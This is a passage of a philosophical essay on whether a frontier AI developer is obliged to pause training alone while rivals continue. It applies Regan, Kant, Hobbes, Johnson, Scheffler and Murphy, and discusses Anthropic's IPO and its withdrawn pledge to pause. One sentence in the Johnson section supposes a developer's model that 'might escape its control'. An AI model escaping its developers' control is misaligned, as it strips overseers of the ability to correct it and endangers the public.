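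The fact that the two are in the same position also does not show that they should do the same thing. In another of Regan's cases, the world gets 3 if Whiff and Poof both push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If they must act alike, they will both push and miss the best result. Developers might be in this position if the safest arrangement were for one to stop training and work on safety while another supplied advanced models to test. Developers with equal duties may therefore need to act differently.

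Regan shows that crediting each participant with an equal share of what the group achieves can also give the wrong answer about whether to join. In one example, a project worth 110 units needs 60 people out of 100, and anyone who stays out can produce 1 unit alone. If 99 people have joined, Jones's share would be 1.1 units, so by this method he should join too, although the project already has 39 more people than it needs. In the other example, the project is worth 50 units and exactly 59 people have joined. Jones's share would be less than 1 unit, so by this method he should stay out, although the whole benefit depends on him.

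In practice, Whiff has to choose without knowing what Poof will do. Pushing is the better bet only if the chance that Poof will push is above 6/16, or 37.5 per cent. If each puts the other's chance of pushing at 30 per cent, neither will push, and each will seem to have been right about the other.

The difficulty also depends on the zeros in the table for the outcomes where only one developer pauses. If those outcomes were worth 7, each developer would do best to pause whatever the other did, and act utilitarianism would be enough to require both to pause. The difficulty arises only if a lone pause is worse than no pause, as the harm argument claims, or if the developer's own losses outweigh whatever good the pause does.

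### Universal law

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contains the best-known principle for deriving what one person should do from what everyone should do. Kant wrote that you should act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, such as "when I need money, I'll borrow it and falsely promise to repay". If everyone acted on that maxim, nobody would believe such promises and they would no longer get anyone a loan, so the borrower can't will it as a law for everyone.

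A developer that thinks a joint pause would be best can't will that everyone should race to win whatever the danger. It can will that everyone should pause, but it can also will that each should pause if the others do. This conditional maxim doesn't defeat itself when everyone adopts it. If all the developers had already paused, it would keep them paused, but if they are all still training, it lets each wait for the rest. They can therefore all follow it and never pause, just as Whiff and Poof can both satisfy act utilitarianism and still miss the best outcome. So whether universal law requires a lone pause depends on which maxim we test.

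Kantians reply that the relevant maxim is the principle the company actually acts on, not just any description that fits the act. Anthropic could truthfully describe its policy as continuing "if founded by former employees of OpenAI", and universalising that would change almost nothing, but nobody there acts on such a principle. "Pause if the others do" is a company's maxim only if it really would pause when the others did. When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, its rivals' responses were a poor test of their maxims, because a company waiting for every rival to stop could consistently carry on. A developer can make its condition more believable by publishing in advance which rivals must stop and what evidence it would accept that they have.

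Kant himself thought that a duty still holds when other people behave wrongly. In the *Groundwork*, he imagines a community in which everyone acts on principles that all could share. He grants that a person can't count on others to follow those principles, but says that they bind her all the same. In a 1797 essay, he argued that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding.

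Many of Kant's admirers find this hard to accept. Christine Korsgaard, in "The Right to Lie" (1986), suggests that people should live by his ideal where they can, but needn't where it would make them tools of evil. By that standard, a developer might decline to pause if its restraint would give a reckless rival the means to do great harm. It would not have that excuse if its rivals were about as careful.

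Kant was also more patient about disarmament than about lying. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that states should abolish standing armies "in time", and he let them delay as long as they kept that goal. He allowed no delay for some other rules, including a ban on using assassins and poisoners, because using them would destroy the trust needed for any later peace. A Kantian therefore has to decide whether training a dangerous model is more like keeping an army or hiring a poisoner. The army comparison fits best if the model protects people from a rival's model, and much less well if it is only another model that could kill everyone.

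Vitalik appeals to a similar principle, drawn from Kant and the Golden Rule, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks Plan C, in which the careful companies race ahead to gain time for safety work, is the exact opposite of this principle.

Plan C does badly if its maxim is that any company that believes itself the most careful should race to the front, since every company can believe that. Alexander might narrow the maxim so that only the developer that really is the most careful should continue. If everyone followed that rule correctly, there would be no race. But each company has to judge for itself how careful it is, so a fair test has to assume that companies judge themselves as generously as they usually do, and then they would race again. Vitalik also asks whether the typical conflict is between right and wrong, or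 between two sides with equally good reasons to think they are right.

Vitalik's principle supports SURA much less strongly. The world would be better if everyone stopped regardless of what others did, but also if everyone stopped as soon as the others were willing and worked to make them willing in the meantime. Both maxims pass because applying the principle means imagining that everyone complies, and the maxims differ mainly in what they require when some people don't.

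### Rules for a world where most people comply

Rule consequentialists judge acts by rules, and judge the rules by what would result if people generally accepted them. In the version in Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), an act is wrong when it breaks the code that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalised it. Hooker takes this majority to be about 90 per cent.

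Such a code would very likely forbid building a system that might kill everyone until there was good evidence that it was safe. If nine in ten engineers, investors and officials had grown up with that rule, there would hardly be a race. But a developer has to act in a world where they haven't. Even the small minority that Hooker allows for would be a problem in an industry of five companies, because a single company that ignores the rule is 20 per cent of the industry.

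The standard objection to rule consequentialism is that following the best rules for an ideal world can be catastrophic in this one, as it might be if Glover's state disarmed alone. Hooker answers that the ideal code would itself include a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, which would override most of the other rules when they conflicted. Under that rule, for example, someone would have to break a promise to meet a friend for lunch if keeping it meant leaving a child to drown.

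Disasters are rare in ordinary life, so this clause seldom overrides the other rules. In frontier AI, though, it would apply to almost every major training run. A developer that accepts the harm argument will say it must continue in order to prevent a disaster, and one that rejects the argument will say it must pause for the same reason. The rule against building dangerous systems then has little effect on the decision, which again depends on which course is more dangerous.

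A rule consequentialist can still resist that conclusion. A code that let people break its rules whenever their own forecasts favoured doing so would have bad results, because people make forecasts that suit them. The best version of the disaster clause would therefore require strong evidence, preferably checked by outsiders. A developer couldn't use the clause to justify continuing if its only evidence were its own slightly unfavourable opinion of its rivals.

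### Cooperating with the willing

In Regan's own solution, each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best results. The agent then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. Regan credits the economist Roy Harrod with much the same idea. Harrod thought that before following a useful practice that isn't generally followed, a person should ask whether enough would be gained if only conscientious people followed it.

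The table applies four principles to the case of the two buttons, with pausing in place of pushing.

| Principle | Result if both follow it | Result if the other continues regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Do what is best, given what the other does | 10 or 6 | 6 |
| Pause if the other does | 10 or 6 | 6 |
| Pause, whatever the other does | 10 | 0 |
| Cooperate with whoever else is cooperating | 10 | 6 |

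Only Regan's rule secures the best available result in both columns. If both developers follow it, each recognises that the other is willing to cooperate, and both pause. If one won't cooperate, the other does whatever is best given that refusal. *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a post on LessWrong, works through this second case and concludes that if Poof has decided not to push for reasons of his own, Whiff should find this out and not push either.

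If two of five developers are willing, they would choose the best plan they could carry out while the other three raced. That might be a pause by both or something else, such as pooling their safety research. Alexander's order of preference has the same structure, with a pause by everyone first and a pause among the safety-minded companies second. If only one developer is willing, it forms a group of one, and Regan's rule requires exactly what act utilitarianism requires, so the rule gives no developer an extra duty to pause alone.

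The main logical worry is that the rule is circular. Whiff's willingness to cooperate seems to depend on Poof's, which in turn depends on Whiff's. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed Harrod's version as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan devotes two difficult chapters to showing that his own version is neither, though he admits that the theory has a defect and that he says relatively little about how to practise it.

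Even if he succeeds, real companies can't read each other's intentions. Each might be willing to pause, wrongly conclude that the others aren't, and continue. But the rule also requires developers to find out who is willing, so a developer that merely assumes its rivals would refuse hasn't followed it. It has to ask them and be prepared to show that it would cooperate itself.

### Reasons without willing partners

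Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, accepts Regan's argument that good joint action gives each member of a group a reason to play a part in it. He rejects the condition that the other members must be willing. He says their unwillingness usually weakens the reason, but doesn't remove it.

Woodard's main example is George, the chemist who must decide whether to take a job in weapons research. In Woodard's version, the chemist who would replace him would work just as hard and as well, so refusing makes no difference to the research. The best thing all the chemists could do together is stop such research, and George's part in that is to refuse. He has a reason to take the job because it would help his family, but he also has a reason to refuse, which comes from a moratorium that will never happen. Woodard thinks he ought to refuse.

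He reaches the opposite conclusion about the visitor who can save nineteen prisoners by shooting one. The visitor also has a reason to play his part in a pattern where nobody shoots anyone, but saving nineteen lives is a much stronger reason to shoot. George's refusal hurts mainly George and his family, whereas other people would die if the visitor refused.

The same contrast applies to a lone pause. If the futility argument is right, pausing costs the company money and leaves everyone else as safe as before, so the company is in George's position. Woodard's reason could then be strong enough to require the pause even though it would achieve nothing. If the harm argument is right, a lone pause puts everyone in more danger. The company then looks more like the visitor, and the added danger would probably outweigh its reason to do its part. Futility is therefore a much weaker excuse for not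 pausing on Woodard's view than on Regan's.

Woodard's critics ask how a moratorium that never happens can make refusing a job rational. He replies that we routinely let unrealised possibilities count. Taking an umbrella on a wet day is worth more because it avoids a soaking, which also never happens. But the soaking would have happened if the person had left the umbrella at home, whereas the moratorium won't happen whatever George does.

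Woodard's better argument starts from how people make plans. Someone deciding whether to volunteer for six months doesn't rule it out because she predicts that she'll sometimes feel lazy. Her options include what she could do, even if she doesn't expect to do it. Woodard thinks the same should hold for groups, so a joint pause counts as an option if each developer could pause, however little it wants to.

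A well-known example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986) counts against this. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he agreed to do it, he would never get round to writing the review. The best thing he could do is accept and write it, yet Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to decline so that somebody else can review the book. If predictions about his own future conduct can change what he ought to do, surely predictions about other people's conduct can too. Woodard concedes part of this in a footnote, where he says that it might be rational for a smoker who will certainly fail to quit to give up trying. He can add that Procrastinate still has some reason to accept, just not a strong enough one.

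Another difficulty is that any person could play a part in countless good patterns of action that nobody else will join. Woodard considers limiting the reason to play one's part to cases where the others are willing to join or are unreasonable to refuse. A developer would then have a reason to pause if its rivals shared its fears but wanted to win, and perhaps none if they had studied the evidence and honestly thought the danger remote. However, in his later *Three conceptions of group-based reasons*, Woodard (2017) still holds that what matters is whether the group's members have the relevant powers. The frontier developers clearly do, so the harder question is how much weight the reason has when most of them won't use those powers.

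### Hobbes on going first

Thomas Hobbes gave an older answer in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651). His laws of nature are rules that reason recommends for staying alive, such as seeking peace and keeping agreements. He wrote that people must always want these laws to take effect, but need not always act on them. Someone who was modest and kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin.

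This gives less freedom than it seems to. Hobbes adds that anyone who doesn't follow the laws, despite having enough assurance that others will, is seeking war. In the previous chapter, he requires people to be willing to give up as much liberty as others will. He also argues, in his reply to a "fool" who thinks it rational to cheat, that once one side has done its part of an agreement, the other must too. Kavka called the resulting principle the copper rule: do to others as they do to you.

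This means a developer must sincerely want a joint pause and be ready to join one as soon as it has good assurance that the others will too, but it needn't pause first. A company that said it wanted a pause but resisted every means of verifying one would fail even this test.

Hobbes excuses people from going first because it might get them killed. A company that loses six weeks, or even its place at the frontier, isn't in that kind of danger. His argument is also weaker when protecting oneself harms bystanders. He thought that people without a government had a right to anything that might help preserve them, including one another's bodies, but few philosophers now accept this. He was also writing about people without a government, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have one and can ask it for assurance that the others will pause too.

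Kant agreed with Hobbes more than his views on lying suggest. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he wrote that nobody has to respect another person's possessions without equal assurance in return. But he thought that people without this assurance had a duty to leave that condition by setting up a common authority, and that wanting to remain in it was seriously wrong. If the same holds for the AI race, a developer that is content with a race it could help to end is at fault, even if it doesn't have to pause first.

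### Restrain yourself or work for an agreement?

Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, reaches a similar conclusion about environmental problems. He imagines herders who share an overgrazed pasture. Each herder keeps all the milk and meat from an extra animal, while everyone shares the damage. As with the fishing boats, the others can take whatever one herder leaves.

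Johnson thinks most people would say that each herder must cut her herd to a size the pasture could support if everyone did the same, whatever the others actually do. He calls this answer Kantian and rejects it. No single herd is large enough to damage the pasture, so the only reason to cut one is to help save the pasture, and a lone cut has no reasonable chance of doing that. He thinks a herder's duty is instead to work for an agreement that limits every herd, and to keep to it once it exists. Others cannot take away the benefit of her organising in the way they can take the grass she saves by cutting her herd.

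Johnson doesn't object in principle to a person holding back when others don't. Doing so may keep up a campaigner's spirits, test new ways of living or convince others that she is sincere. He thinks it becomes wrong if it replaces organising or leaves the people who depend on her in serious need. He also thinks we can't expect companies to adopt expensive protections that put them at a competitive disadvantage, but that they deserve condemnation if they actively oppose an agreement that would bind them all.

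Johnson says that his argument doesn't cover anyone whose own use could damage the commons regardless of what others do. A frontier developer whose next model might escape its control, or help someone make a weapon, is in that position, so it can't use his argument to justify training the model while it campaigns for a coordinated pause. The argument applies much better to a company further behind, whose models add to the competitive pressure without being very dangerous themselves.

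Another of Johnson's examples makes it harder still for the developer to justify continuing. People are throwing pebbles onto a pile that will eventually crush an innocent man. No single pebble hurts him, and no one thrower can save him by stopping. Johnson doesn't want to excuse the throwers, so he has to explain how they differ from the herders. His main answer is that a collective agreement already exists among the throwers, because shared morality forbids helping to kill innocent people. He would judge them less harshly if a dictator had threatened their families, but he wouldn't excuse them if they threw for a reward.

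If a developer's leaders believe that their work might help to kill people, the company seems closer to the throwers than to the herders. Its leaders don't need a new treaty to know that it shouldn't contribute to innocent deaths, and its rewards are mostly money and influence. The company can reply that it is trying to save the man under the pebbles, but that reply relies on the harm argument, not on the lack of an agreement.

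In *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, Kahn agrees with Johnson's analysis but gives another reason for the duty to organise. Johnson bases the duty on a general obligation to promote the common good, and nobody can say exactly how much time or effort that obligation requires. Kahn argues that people who would otherwise contribute to a harm must also seek a collective solution as a reasonable precaution against harming others. A developer would then owe much more than a bystander who supports a pause, and could not meet the duty by giving an occasional speech in favour of one.

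Marion Hourdequin answered Johnson in 2010 with an argument from integrity. Hedberg (2018) sets out and defends this argument in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. Johnson accepts that people should work for a political solution to climate change. Hourdequin argues that a person of integrity makes her private conduct match her public commitments, so someone who campaigns for lower emissions should also avoid frivolous emissions of her own. Hedberg compares a campaigner who doesn't avoid them to a plantation owner who calls for abolition while keeping slaves.

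A developer that calls for a joint pause but keeps training may be a hypocrite, depending on why it thinks everyone should stop. A citizen can campaign for higher taxes without sending the government extra money, because she thinks everyone should pay more and never said she should pay alone. A slave owner who calls for abolition but keeps his slaves has no such defence, because he wrongs each person he enslaves whatever other owners do. If a developer thinks training is wrong because it endangers people without their consent, its position resembles the slave owner's. If it only thinks the industry's combined pace is too fast, it can consistently wait for the others to agree to pause.

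The integrity argument also applies only to commitments a company has made. Amodei wants the industry to slow down but opposes a halt, so Anthropic isn't being hypocritical just by training new models. But his position would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic going as fast as it could.

Hedberg allows an exception for emissions that serve the campaign, such as Al Gore's flights to give talks on climate change. This exception better fits a company that keeps selling its present models to pay for its campaign than one that trains a more dangerous model, though the second company might argue that it must stay at the frontier to be influential enough to win an agreement. Gore's flights add almost nothing to global warming and don't push oil companies to drill faster, whereas a frontier training run may add a serious danger of its own and makes it harder for rivals to slow down.

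Hourdequin's other argument is that people's conduct influences others. When it doesn't match their stated commitments, others begin to doubt their sincerity. Frontier developers already face this doubt. Vitalik says it is natural to wonder whether people who believe AI could soon destroy the world, yet keep building it, are "some kind of death cult". Hourdequin also thinks that restraint can change the problem itself, because people who see others holding back may become more willing to trust them and to reciprocate.

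Johnson later accepted that people should make some cuts of their own, but only limited ones that help them to organise. He still denied that anyone must cut as far as a fair agreement would require before that agreement exists. Applied to AI, his revised view could require a developer to pause long enough and openly enough to convince its rivals and the government that it was serious about a joint pause. Hourdequin expects such restraint to influence others more than Johnson thinks it would, so she would presumably ask for more of it. The pauses of 2026 can't settle who is right, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered to extend its pause if the other joined in.

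## When may a developer decline a pause that would do good?

Suppose a developer has allowed for the harm argument and for the chance that rivals will follow, and concludes that a lone pause would cut the risk of human extinction by half a percentage point. A maximising consequentialist would tell it to pause unless some other option did more good. Most people are more lenient. We don't blame someone for not entering a burning house to rescue someone else, or for keeping savings that would do more good in a poor country. A developer might likewise claim that a pause would be too great a sacrifice, or that it needn't make up for rivals who aren't doing their part.

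### The right to favour one's own projects

Samuel Scheffler defended this leniency in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He thought people naturally care about their own lives and commitments far more than those things matter from an impartial standpoint, and that morality should leave room for this. His "agent-centred prerogative" lets each person multiply her own losses by some number when she compares them with benefits to others. If the number is 100, she may refuse to give up a finger to save the fingers of 50 strangers, but she must give it up to save those of 200. She may still choose to make the sacrifice for fewer. Scheffler didn't say what the number should be.

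Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that Scheffler's prerogative permits too much. Suppose it lets a man keep $10,000 that would have saved a stranger's life. It should then also let him kill his uncle to inherit $10,000, because he gains as much and his victim loses as much. Scheffler's theory has no separate rule against harming people, so it gives no basis for distinguishing the two cases. Adding such a rule would repair the theory, as would allowing a much smaller multiplier on a person's own interests for harms she causes than for harms she fails to prevent. Either repair weakens a developer's excuse for not pausing, since some of the danger comes from its own training runs.

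Whether the excuse holds also depends on how the developer's loss compares with the deaths a pause would prevent. Half a percentage point of extinction risk, for eight billion people, is 40 million expected deaths. Even someone who would die as a result of pausing would have to count their own life about 40 million times as much as anyone else's to justify refusing. Nobody at an AI company would die because it paused, though they might lose a great deal of money. Anthropic's share offering on 19 November valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If a pause destroyed all of that value, it would cost $37,500 for each expected death it prevented. The US Department of Transportation counts a safety measure as worthwhile at roughly $13 million per death prevented, nearly 350 times as much.

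The prerogative does matter when the reduction in risk is far smaller. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $15 billion. At $13 million a life, the pause is impartially worth that cost if it saves at least 1,150 lives in expectation, which means cutting the risk of extinction by one chance in seven million. If the developer may count its own losses ten times over, it may decline unless the pause saves about 11,500 lives, or one chance in 700,000. Between those two figures, pausing would be best, but the developer may decline. A reduction of half a percentage point is about 3,500 times the upper figure, so a somewhat larger multiplier would still not permit the developer to decline a pause that achieved it.

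### Does a company have projects of its own?

A company could have a prerogative only if it were the kind of thing that can have one. Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that a company can have intentions of its own, because its procedures turn many people's acts into decisions that may not match any one person's. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed this idea in *Group Agency* (2011). For example, three directors might agree that the company should pause if and only if its model is dangerous and its safeguards are too weak.

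| | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards too weak? | Should the company pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the first two questions and act on the answers, the company will pause even though two of the three think it shouldn't. If they vote only on the last question, it will carry on even though a majority accepts each of the reasons for stopping. Since the outcome depends on the company's rules as well as the directors' opinions, it makes sense to hold the company responsible for what it does.

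But a company can have responsibilities without having a prerogative. Scheffler's argument for the prerogative starts from what it's like to have a life of one's own, and a company has no such life. Losses to a company matter only because they are losses to people, so any prerogative the company has must come from those people.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-sale prospectus. If they pooled their prerogatives to refuse the pause, each would be weighing her own losses against more than 7,500 expected deaths. The pause would also lower each employee's own risk of dying. At $13 million a life, a cut of half a percentage point in that risk is worth $65,000 to her, so an employee who would lose less than that has a selfish reason to support the pause. Many would lose more, since the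 listing was expected to create thousands of paper millionaires, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

The seven founders have the most to lose. Khaleej Times puts their combined stakes at nearly $150 billion at the offer price. However, they have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so most of their loss would fall on good causes. They can therefore argue against a pause without appealing to any prerogative, because the money could save lives. Suppose a pause reduced the value of their stakes by a tenth, which would cost the charities $12 billion. At $5,000 a life, roughly what the best malaria charities spend, that money would save 2.4 million people. This is a serious loss, but it's only 6 per cent of the 40 million, and the money would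 save fewer people in practice because the price per life would rise if those charities spent so much.

### What investors and staff can ask for

Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that a company's managers work for its owners and should make them as much money as the law and ordinary ethical custom allow. On this view, a manager who gives up profit for a social purpose is spending other people's money. Even if that's right, shareholders can't permit managers to do what the shareholders may not do themselves. If it would be wrong for an investor to endanger strangers for a dividend, it would also be wrong for her to hire someone to do it.

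Anthropic's investors also have less reason than most to expect profit to come first. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose, in this case the responsible development of AI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Anthropic warned in its prospectus that this could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests. It also told them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

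Public shareholders also can't force Anthropic to keep training. The founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A Los Angeles Times commentary, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), complains that ordinary shareholders must trust the founders to do the right thing. That may be a fair complaint, but the founders' control also means that they can't blame shareholders if they decide to race.

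Investors have some grounds to object to a pause. In a draft of the prospectus, Anthropic told them that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Zvi reads the version Anthropic published in late October as ruling out any unilateral step to slow down other than letting in outside evaluators. Someone who bought shares on that basis could reasonably feel misled by a long pause a few months later. She could demand an honest explanation and some care with her money, but not that the company endanger other people to protect her investment.

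The company's debts and contracts are a more practical limit on pausing. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, almost all for computing, of which about $70 billion falls due within a year. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised over $100 billion more. It could therefore keep up its payments through a pause of a few months, especially as it would still be selling its current models. After several years without a new model it might default, and its employees would lose their jobs and savings. The harm from pausing therefore rises steeply with the length of the pause, and financial commitments that excuse a developer from a three-year pause may not excuse it from a three-month one.

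### Doing more than one's share

A joint pause would delay every developer's next product but leave their ranking much as it is, whereas a lone pause lets rivals take the pausing company's customers and investors. Suppose a three-month pause would cost each of five developers $5 billion if they all paused, but would cost one of them $25 billion if it paused alone. That developer could object to paying an extra $20 billion just because the other four won't pay anything.

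Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that beneficence, the duty to promote other people's good, is a project everyone shares. Others' failure to do their part should not increase what the rest of us owe, so nobody has to end up worse off than she would be if everyone complied from now on. On this view, a developer may decline a pause that would take it past that limit, but it must still do as much good as it can within the limit. It would therefore have to accept losses of up to $5 billion, perhaps by pausing for a shorter time.

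The limit may be lower still. A joint pause would also make the developer's owners and staff safer. If that safety were worth more to them than the lost revenue, full compliance would leave them better off than they are now, and Murphy's view seems to require no sacrifice from them. Full compliance has this effect in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, because each player prefers a joint pause to a joint race. So the more dangerous the race is to the people running it, the less Murphy's view requires each of them to sacrifice to slow it alone. This strange result is a reason to doubt that the limit suits a danger that threatens everyone.

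Some companies may feel that they have already sacrificed their share. In October the campaigner Nathan Calvin published a list of Anthropic's decisions that, in his view, cast doubt on its commitment to safety. Amodei answered with a list of the company's sacrifices, which Zvi reproduces. Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that they block legitimate biologists, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies controlled from China. Zvi accepts that such steps were costly, though he thinks Anthropic had to take several of them for other reasons. Under Murphy's limit, they would earn the company little credit, because the limit compares what a person would lose now with what she would lose if everyone complied from now on.

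The usual objection to Murphy comes from rescue cases. Two adults come across two drowning children, and each adult could easily save one. One adult walks away. The other has done her fair share once she has pulled out the first child, but almost everyone thinks she must go back for the second. Murphy suggests that we may be reacting to the callousness of stopping at one, which is a fault of character, and that our reaction doesn't prove she has a further duty. This is hard to accept when going back would take her only a few minutes.

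Declining becomes easier to accept as the extra sacrifice grows and the extra benefit shrinks. If a rescuer who had saved one child would probably lose a leg saving a second, we might well think that she had done enough. The developer's case is much closer to one in which she would only get her clothes wet. If its pause would prevent 40 million expected deaths, the unfair part of the cost, $20 billion, comes to $500 per expected death prevented.

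The fairness argument also applies only to duties of beneficence, as Murphy recognises. Imagine ten factories that poison a river. Each could stop by fitting an expensive filter, but if only one does so, the other nine will undercut its prices. That factory's owner has a legitimate grievance against the other nine, and perhaps against the government. But the people downstream are asking him to stop poisoning them, not to give them charity, and the added expense doesn't excuse him from stopping.

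A pause may do good both by removing the danger of the developer's own system and by inducing rivals to slow down. Suppose the first accounts for a tenth of a percentage point of the half-point reduction in risk, and the second for the other four-tenths. Influencing rivals is a form of beneficence, and the developer may be able to argue that it has done its fair share of that. But the tenth of a point from its own system, or eight million expected deaths, is harm the developer would cause by not pausing, and a fair-shares argument doesn't apply to it. The argument therefore helps a developer most when its own models are nearly harmless and its pause would do good mainly by influencing rivals.

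### A promise already made

A promise can remove both excuses. If you promise to help a friend move house, you can't back out on the grounds that lifting furniture is hard work, since you knew that when you promised. Nor can you back out if the friend's brother doesn't turn up, unless you made his help a condition. A developer that has publicly promised to pause regardless of what its rivals do might therefore have to make a pause that would otherwise be optional.

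Whether Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 depends partly on what it led people to expect. T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that someone who deliberately assures others she will do something, knowing they want the assurance, must do it unless they release her or she has a special justification. Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment" meant to establish "clear expectations and accountability", but it also wrote that the framework would "evolve over time" and promised a formal process for changing it. Anthropic still summarised the original policy in version 2.2 (May 2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

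Some Anthropic employees put the commitment more strongly in conversation. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Evan Hubinger telling a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic would pause were "very clear". Habryka recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses had himself bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Hubinger has since replied that he was describing what the conditions were, not claiming that they would never change.

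People relied on the pledge in different ways. Zvi says that many people worried about AI saw the policy as a compromise, in which they accepted further scaling because a pause would follow if safeguards fell behind. Habryka thinks the policy made it socially acceptable for employees to work at Anthropic and led critics to leave them alone. Ruben Bloom says that employees cited the policy to him to justify working for a company in the AI race, after an earlier assurance that Anthropic would not push the frontier had lapsed. A sceptic can reasonably ask how many people would have acted differently without the pause clause, since much of this evidence is recollections of private conversations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, says he never had any faith in the policy, so he can't claim to have relied on it.

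Anthropic's right to revise its policy may not release it from its commitment to pause alone. A landlord who reserves the right to update the house rules may change the day for putting out the bins, but can't use that right to end the lease. In 2023 Anthropic said that updates would define higher safety levels and make "course corrections" to existing ones. Removing the commitment to pause alone looks like a bigger change than that. Zvi rejects the idea that the removal was a natural development of a living document.

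Openness still matters. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a less open change in May 2025. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level, including tests for warning signs, before it trained models that needed the third. It then released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without those detailed tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The main page of Anthropic's version history did not mention the dropped promise, though a marked-up document linked from it did.

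By contrast, Anthropic announced the 2026 withdrawal prominently and gave its reasons before any pause was clearly due, so people relying on the pledge could stop. But the notice didn't help anyone who had already taken a job because of the pledge, or had kept quiet when she would otherwise have objected. A pledge to pause is also a little like fire insurance. If an insurer cancels a policy while a fire is moving up the street, the owner gets notice before her house burns but loses the protection just when she is likely to need it.

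Changed circumstances could release the company more completely. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may withdraw from a treaty because of a fundamental change only if the parties didn't foresee it and it radically transforms what the state still has to do. Sam Bowman of Anthropic says the company misjudged what the political environment would be by now. But it had foreseen that rivals might keep racing, since it wrote a footnote about their dangerous models and an exception for emergencies. It has a better case based on its discoveries that its tests were inconclusive and that the strongest security measures may be beyond any single company. These discoveries could have turned a promise to pause until safeguards caught up into a promise to stop permanently.

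Amodei defends the new policy as necessary for flexibility, according to Zvi. But giving up flexibility is the point of a promise, so wanting it back can't be enough to end one. The argument that pausing would cause harm would be enough if it were true, because a promise to one group rarely justifies endangering everyone else, but it doesn't apply when the pause would reduce the danger.

Even the critics don't think the pledge alone should decide the matter. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, although he would hold the company accountable for breaking its word. He also thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but for reasons other than the pledge. Zvi similarly says that breaking a promise can be right and still have bad consequences. One is that rivals and governments now have less reason to believe the next pledge,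 which matters if Anthropic ever hopes to bring about a joint pause through a conditional pledge.

So the pledge probably turned some optional pauses into required ones while it was in force, and it still creates some obligation. If a pause would do good and Anthropic objected only that it was expensive and that no other developer was bearing the same expense, people who had trusted the 2023 policy could fairly answer that the company had already agreed to those terms. They couldn't say this to a rival that had never promised anything. Amodei's assurance in November that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in building AI safely has also given people something new to rely on.

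### Where "optional" is the right verdict

Suppose a company is in fifth place and has never promised to pause. Its next model will be less capable than several that the public can already use, so training it adds almost no danger. If the company paused, the leaders would feel slightly less pressure, which might reduce the risk of extinction by about one chance in a million. But the company would probably lose its investors, and its employees would lose their jobs. People might admire the company for pausing, but it wouldn't wrong anyone by carrying on.

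A leading developer could be in a similar position if it has paused for as long as a fair joint pause would require and has good evidence, checked by outsiders, that its next model is safe. It might then have no duty to pause for another month if doing so had only a slight chance of helping to persuade a rival to pause. If the extra month had a real prospect of cutting the risk by half a percentage point, the comparison with the second child would apply again and the developer would have to continue the pause.

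A developer may also decline a pause when an alternative would do about as well. For example, it might find that assigning staff to a joint safety project would do about as much good as having the same staff pause for two months. It may then choose either option, but it must do one of them. Uncertainty alone doesn't make a pause optional, since a developer that can't tell how much good a pause would do still has to act on its best estimate.

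These cases all involve small effects, unusually safe models or an equally good alternative. But if a developer's leaders think that their next training run adds even a one in a thousand chance of extinction, and that a pause would remove it, then by their own estimate pausing would prevent about eight million deaths in expectation.

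## What can be required short of an open-ended pause?

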